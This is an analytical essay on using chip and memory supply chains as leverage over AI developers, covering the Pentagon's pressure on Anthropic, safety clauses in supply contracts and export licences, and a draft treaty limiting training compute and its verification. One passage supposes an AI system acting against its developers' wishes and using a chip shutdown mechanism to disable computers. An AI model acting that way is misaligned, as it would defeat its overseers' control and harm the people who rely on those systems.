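Removing the restrictions from the contract would not fully answer this concern. A developer with strong moral views could train those views into its next model, where they might be hard to find. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the D.C. Circuit majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

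Anthropic agreed in March that operational decisions belong to the military, and said its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to act lawfully protects Americans less than it seems to. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept these limits.

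On sabotage, Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot change or switch off a model once the military has it, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new model before use. The government did not dispute this in Lin's court. It also conceded that Claude posed no greater technical risk than other companies' models, so its only remaining ground was its distrust of Anthropic.

The argument about control gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else. It is a much weaker reason to label Anthropic a potential saboteur, and it does not justify interfering with a contractor's civilian business. The concern about future models is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss a subtle flaw. But by April, officials were discussing uses of Anthropic's new Mythos model with the company. They would be unlikely to do that if they expected the company to tamper with its models.

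### A threat through suppliers and customers

This is the clearest attempt at leverage over deployment, judged by the five questions used for the other cases. Hegseth made an explicit threat, set a deadline and asked Anthropic to change what its customers could do with a model. South Korea's memory makers are not known to have done any of these things.

The Pentagon used its own spending as leverage, rather than control of a part that Anthropic needed. It tried to make companies that wanted its money stop dealing with Anthropic. The United States had used a similar method when it made European banks choose between Iran and their American business. Sanctions law supported that demand, but Hegseth had only procurement law, so the threat to Anthropic's access to computing was legally weak from the start. The threat to its government sales was much stronger, because the Pentagon can stop buying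 from a company whenever it likes and had other AI suppliers ready.

Anthropic kept both restrictions. It estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, so it either valued the restrictions at more than that or expected the courts to block the worst of the damage. It told Lin that giving up the restrictions would undermine its founding purpose. Refusing was also legal, unlike disobeying the export controls the government imposed in June.

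The punishment could have been motivated by anger at Anthropic rather than bargaining. The government's lawyers later said that the Pentagon feared tampering regardless of its contractual rights, and Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. If that is right, Anthropic had nothing to gain by giving in, and the threat was useless as leverage. But Hegseth had offered that bargain three days earlier. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials apparently still wanted the concession after making a public example of the company.

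## Proposals to use chip supply to enforce AI safety

The Pentagon put pressure on Anthropic's suppliers and customers because it wanted fewer limits on Claude. Some researchers and campaigners want to use the hardware supply chain for the opposite purpose. They would use supply contracts, export licences or treaties to make developers test their models, delay them or not train them at all. No memory maker is known to have made its supply conditional on a safety test.

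### Why hardware attracts safety proposals

Researchers call the control of AI through computing power "compute governance". Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the standard early account of it. They start by comparing hardware with the other things a developer needs. Anyone who gets hold of data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, and the owner may never find out. Hardware is much easier to control:

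- A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, so a government can look for the building and its power supply.
- Officials can count chips and measure how fast they are.
- Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user.
- So few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines behind them that a government needs the cooperation of only a handful.

A government could use these properties to see who can train a large model, steer chips towards some projects and away from others, and punish anyone who breaks a safety rule. Sastry and colleagues describe such options without endorsing them, and say they disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

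Hardware gives more control over how developers train models than over who uses them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but that only a few are needed to run a copy. A developer serving millions of people still needs many accelerators, so a supplier could limit the size of the developer's service. The supplier could do much less to stop a small group from using a finished model to design a virus.

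### Safety conditions in supply contracts

In the simplest design, which needs no new law, a supplier writes a condition into its sales contract and stops deliveries if the customer breaks it. The campaign group PauseAI demanded a strict version at a protest of about 25 people in Amsterdam in December 2025. It wanted ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to supply only customers that commit to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every mental task), accept checks by an independent commission, and require the same of their own business customers.

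The last demand matters most because ASML sells to chipmakers, not AI developers. Each company would have to pass the condition on to its customer through a contract term called a flow-down clause, first from SK hynix or TSMC to Nvidia, then to a cloud company, and finally to the developer.

A milder contract could require only customer checks, like those in Microsoft's agreement with G42, with records that an auditor could inspect. Customer checks are easier to enforce than a safety test because nobody has to judge whether a model is safe, but they don't prevent harm when an approved customer uses a dangerous model.

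Memory makers have little commercial reason to ask for either. They sell more when people use more AI, and all three own shares in Anthropic. They would suffer if a serious accident turned the public against AI, but a maker that gave up sales to prevent one would bear the full cost while its rivals shared the benefit. That cost is small in a shortage, but a maker still seems unlikely to start such a scheme on its own. PauseAI addressed its demands to the Dutch government as well as to ASML.

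### A memory maker asks for a delay

Suppose a memory maker wants a developer to hold back a new model until an outside tester has confirmed that it won't help people make biological weapons. Their contract bars the developer from offering the model outside the company until the tester issues a certificate. If the developer breaks this term, the memory maker can stop deliveries. The numbers that follow are invented.

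The clause first has to bind the developer. A developer that buys memory directly can sign it. Otherwise, a chip designer and a cloud company have to pass the condition on, and either may refuse. Applying the condition only to accelerators that contain the memory maker's products would not work well. Suppose the maker supplies 40% of the designer's memory, and the developer receives a tenth of the designer's accelerators. The designer could give the developer only accelerators built with other makers' memory and sell the others to customers that the clause doesn't affect. The maker would therefore have to demand that the designer stop selling any accelerators to a developer that skips the test. That is a much bigger request, and Nvidia would have little reason to accept it from one of its three memory suppliers.

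The chipmaker then has to prove a breach. Private access for selected customers is harder to detect than a public launch, so the contract must say whether it counts as a release. The chipmaker must also confirm that the developer launched the model the tester examined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to check. The tester examines the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's secrets from the other. The tester can then compare the model's code and weights with those the developer uses in its public service. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist attacks by a determined state, but a commercial contract faces a weaker threat.

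A memory maker knows little about biological weapons or AI, but it only has to check whether the tester has issued a certificate, much as a mortgage lender can require insurance without inspecting the wiring. Testing the model is harder, because the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, according to Scher and Thiergart. Even a competent tester could therefore pass a dangerous model or fail a safe one.

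The penalty must also cost the developer more than waiting does. Suppose the model would earn $500 million in profit a month and the test takes three months, so waiting costs $1.5 billion. The maker delivers memory four times a year, and each missed delivery costs the developer $1 billion in profit unless it finds memory elsewhere.

| Deliveries withheld | Loss if rivals replace none | Loss if rivals replace half |
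|---|---|---|
| One | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Two | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Four | $4 billion | $2 billion |

Withholding one delivery is never enough to deter the developer from skipping the test. Withholding two is enough only if rival suppliers can replace less than a quarter of the memory. Withholding a full year's deliveries would be enough even if rivals replaced half, provided the memory maker is certain to prove the breach. If the maker had only a 60% chance of proving it, the developer's expected loss would fall from $2 billion to $1.2 billion, and the developer would gain by skipping the test.

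The memory maker could instead demand money from a developer that launches a model early. However, US courts generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that punishes a breach rather than estimating the other side's loss, and the maker loses almost nothing from an early launch. A better contract would offer the developer extra memory after the test, since an offer gives it less reason than a threat to look for another supplier.

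In a shortage, the maker can resell the memory it withholds at once, probably to one of the developer's rivals. If that rival has not accepted the same condition, the penalty moves computing power from a developer that skipped one test to one that never agreed to any. The maker could store the memory instead, but then it would bear the cost of the penalty itself. The clause improves safety reliably only if other buyers also accept it and the developer can't buy from a memory maker that doesn't require it.

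### Competition law and private abuse

That points towards all three memory makers acting together, which competition law makes risky. A company can usually choose its own customers and terms, although a dominant one has less freedom. Competitors that agree to refuse a customer may be running an illegal boycott, and acting for a good cause is a weak legal defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument for assuming that competition itself was harmful. The memory makers would also attract suspicion because all three have taken part in fixing DRAM prices. In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) agreed to pay US fines of $300 million and $185 million for it, while Micron avoided a fine by cooperating.

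Each maker could independently decide to require the same public certificate, which would be legally safer than coordinating. But the first to do so would risk losing customers to the others. A government order covering all of them would remove that disadvantage. US courts have sometimes excused conduct that a foreign government compelled, but that defence is narrow, and a government's encouragement wouldn't be enough.

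The law is strict partly because companies can abuse this kind of power. A memory maker that owns shares in Anthropic would benefit if a slow test delayed a model from OpenAI. It could also offer to overlook a missing certificate in return for a larger order. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a company's decisions are most dangerous to people's rights when its service is important and hard to replace, its reasons are hidden, and nobody can effectively review what it decides. Marciniak writes about large technology companies in Europe, but decisions made under a secret safety clause in a memory contract would meet all these conditions.

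A chipmaker could reduce the danger by publishing its safety clause, applying it to every customer, giving the tester a deadline and letting an independent body hear appeals. It should not choose the tester alone. These safeguards would make the scheme fairer but also more like public regulation, which a government is better placed to run.

### Safety conditions in export licences

A government can attach conditions to chip export licences, apply them to every seller, and refuse a buyer's next application if the buyer breaks them. The American chip deals with the Gulf are a working precedent, although most of their known terms concern where the chips are and who can access them. A licence could also require outside safety testing of a buyer's new models before the buyer offers them to the public.

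Officials can't enforce such terms if they can't find the chips. The US Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make diversion of advanced chips detectable. In November 2026, negotiators were considering including it in the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version from March that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman objects that an operator could move illegal chips before an expected audit, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little notice.

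Another method checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message from a server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server. Servers in several places can narrow down the location. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart identify theft of this key as the main weakness, because a thief could make another machine answer in the chip's place.

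The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, as a co-sponsor, wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia neither put anything in writing nor responded to requests for comment.

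Sastry and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which the licence is built into the chip. A small processor on the chip would hold a digital certificate that the regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. This would give a government power over chips it had already allowed to be exported, which is the main thing the Gulf deals lack. They add that chipmakers could use the same mechanism to enforce their own terms of service, so it could make private supply contracts much more powerful too.

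A mechanism for shutting down AI chips would also be dangerous. Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers, or even an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use it to disable important computers. A government could use it against a foreign company during a trade dispute. One remedy is to require several parties to approve an order, just as unlocking some nuclear weapons takes more than one authorised person. But if all of them must approve, any one of them can block a legitimate project. Sastry and colleagues would limit such controls to large-scale computing and to risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

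Political abuse can also damage ordinary export controls. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI argues that states undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general when they use them unilaterally and to coerce others. A safety condition would be easier to defend if the state imposing it applied it equally to its own companies. South Korea, for example, would have to require the same test of its own developers as of Anthropic.

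### Supplier states acting together

Retaliation is still a problem if one government imposes the condition. From 2022 to 2024, the United States pressed the Netherlands to restrict exports of some of ASML's older lithography machines to China. Dylan, a former head of policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior US and Dutch officials for *Challenges to Chokepoints* and found that controlling ASML had helped the Dutch very little in those talks.

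The Dutch appeared to gain some time. They let ASML continue shipments to China into January 2024, and China's share of the company's sales doubled to 29% in 2023. But the Dutch and US governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Netherlands revoked some licences after the United States complained. The United States could have restricted the machines much sooner through its foreign direct product rule. None of the former US officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for waiting, and most said they had wanted to preserve the alliance. The Dutch could hardly threaten to stop selling ASML's most advanced machines either, because a company in San Diego makes their light source.

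This is one case, and former officials may understate how much an ally worried them. Still, ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines, so its failure to provide much leverage is a bad sign for countries with weaker positions. Dylan concludes that a country needs three things:

1. a part that the other side can't easily replace
2. a cutoff that would hurt the other side more than itself
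3. the ability to withstand retaliation for long enough

South Korea meets the first condition for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It would probably fail the other two in a dispute with the United States, which protects it militarily and controls tools that South Korean factories need.

Supplier states would have more leverage if several of them imposed the same condition. Leading accelerators depend on Dutch lithography machines, Japanese photoresist and, usually, South Korean memory. The United States would find it harder to replace three suppliers than one, and more expensive to punish three governments. It could still approach them one at a time and offer an exemption to the first to leave the group. Members would therefore need to agree in advance on what would trigger a cutoff and how they would share the losses, and perhaps delay their rules until enough countries had joined.

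Several authors propose some form of cooperation. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's co-authors, argues that the states that control chip exports should keep doing so, partly because they could later use this control to discourage unsafe and insecure AI development. Belfield counts Japan, South Korea and Taiwan among the relevant US allies, and also proposes a US-led joint AI project. Including the United States avoids American retaliation, but the arrangement would put pressure on an American developer only if Washington agreed.

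An article in Taiwan News proposes a more modest measure, a light framework for coordination among advanced democracies. It argues that these countries keep their AI rules weak because each hopes to become the third AI power after the United States and China. The framework would make basic safeguards easier to adopt while leaving each country in control of its own regulation. Even this could be hard to achieve, since the article's own example, Chip 4, never became a substantial institution. Chip 4 was a semiconductor group proposed in 2022 for the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

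Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become overwhelmingly powerful as a result. It recommends that countries such as Japan and South Korea bargain by offering the help the United States needs to stay ahead of China. The MIT Center for International Studies partly supports this argument, saying that Washington can't substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory and chipmaking equipment. Offering help is much less likely to provoke retaliation than threatening to withhold supplies. But a supplier whose main offer is to help the United States move faster would have trouble asking American developers to slow down.

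The US-led Pax Silica alliance is an existing forum with suitable members. The Netherlands joined in June, alongside Japan, South Korea and the European Commission, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026). The alliance's aims include common standards for new technology, which could in principle cover safety tests. But according to Asia Business Daily's *Despite ASML Dispute, Netherlands Joins U.S. AI Alliance 'Pax Silica'*, Dutch officials were also in Washington to oppose the MATCH Act, a bill to extend American restrictions on chipmaking equipment to allied countries. The members are still arguing about how far the United States can direct their exports, so they are unlikely to use the alliance to put conditions on American companies.

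### Treaties that track chips and limit training

If the United States and China both joined a treaty, suppliers would no longer be acting against the two most powerful home states. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would limit the number of calculations used to train a model.

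| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Must be in a monitored facility |

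These limits fit together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can realistically perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The owner of an unmonitored cluster would need

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

to reach the lower threshold, and about two years to reach the upper one. The upper threshold is strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates the draft, took about three times as many operations.

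Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to find their large clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Running existing models would remain legal. Inspectors would also monitor new chips from the production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and processors onwards. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would normally refuse to sell countries outside the treaty AI chips or the equipment to make them.

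South Korea would therefore have to admit inspectors to its memory-chip plants, but it would not have a vote at first because the treaty's governing council would begin with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Scher and colleagues would allow the council to add states with "specific leverage over AI development", so South Korea could use its position in the memory-chip market to ask for a seat. It has good reason to want one, because the council could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

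The council's powers could also be abused. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run between the two thresholds, so either country could use its veto to hold back the other's companies. The inspectors would also see training code and data, and Scher and colleagues accept that inspections might leak secrets. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, but think the danger of extinction justifies the treaty despite these problems. Someone who considers that danger remote would conclude that the treaty is not justified, since it would stop most progress in general-purpose AI.

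### Whether inspectors could check compliance

Scher and Thiergart examined this problem by reviewing earlier research, consulting experts and roughly estimating how long each method would take to develop. They considered three tasks: finding AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a test result belongs to the right model.

Scher and Thiergart's most encouraging finding is that inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Millions of older chips are harder to find because nobody has kept a central register. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, but Scher and Thiergart thought reliable location checks inside the chips were at least two years away.

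Telling training from ordinary use is more difficult. One promising method is to connect a group of chips (128, for example) to each other at high speed but give the group only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text to and from users, but not the far larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could probably verify many kinds of agreement, but that most of the methods need years of development. Almost two years later, Barnett said that monitoring technology still needed to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

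### How the chokepoint could disappear

Starting from the MIRI draft, Barnett looked for developments that could make such a treaty impossible in future and identified 15 that would weaken it. Barnett judged which of these could cause or worsen others, and rated five as almost impossible for governments to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and because Barnett, Scher and Thiergart all wrote for MIRI, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

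Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, as long as few firms make high-bandwidth memory and lithography machines. If production spread to many countries, governments would find it hard to reverse. Barnett therefore recommends export controls on chipmaking equipment, so that only countries likely to accept inspections can build advanced factories.

Export controls may also encourage the spread they are meant to prevent. ORF Middle East cites a December 2025 Reuters report that China had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. The machine was not yet commercially useful, and China might have built it anyway, but years of controls gave the country a strong reason to try. Some of the former US officials in Dylan's study had also worried that stronger American rules would lead allied companies to design products without American parts.

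Better algorithms could weaken the chokepoint even without new factories. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, developers could train an equally capable one below the draft treaty's upper limit after a little over four years at the slower rate, or less than 14 months at the faster one. The council could lower the limit, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Barnett rates continued progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, which is why the draft treaty also restricts AI research.

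Supplier states therefore have to weigh using their power now against saving it for later. If they wait, better algorithms may make hardware controls ineffective before governments agree on a treaty. But if South Korea used its position in the memory chip market to win access to a particular model, it would give American developers another reason to find different suppliers, and it might have less power to help stop a dangerous model later.
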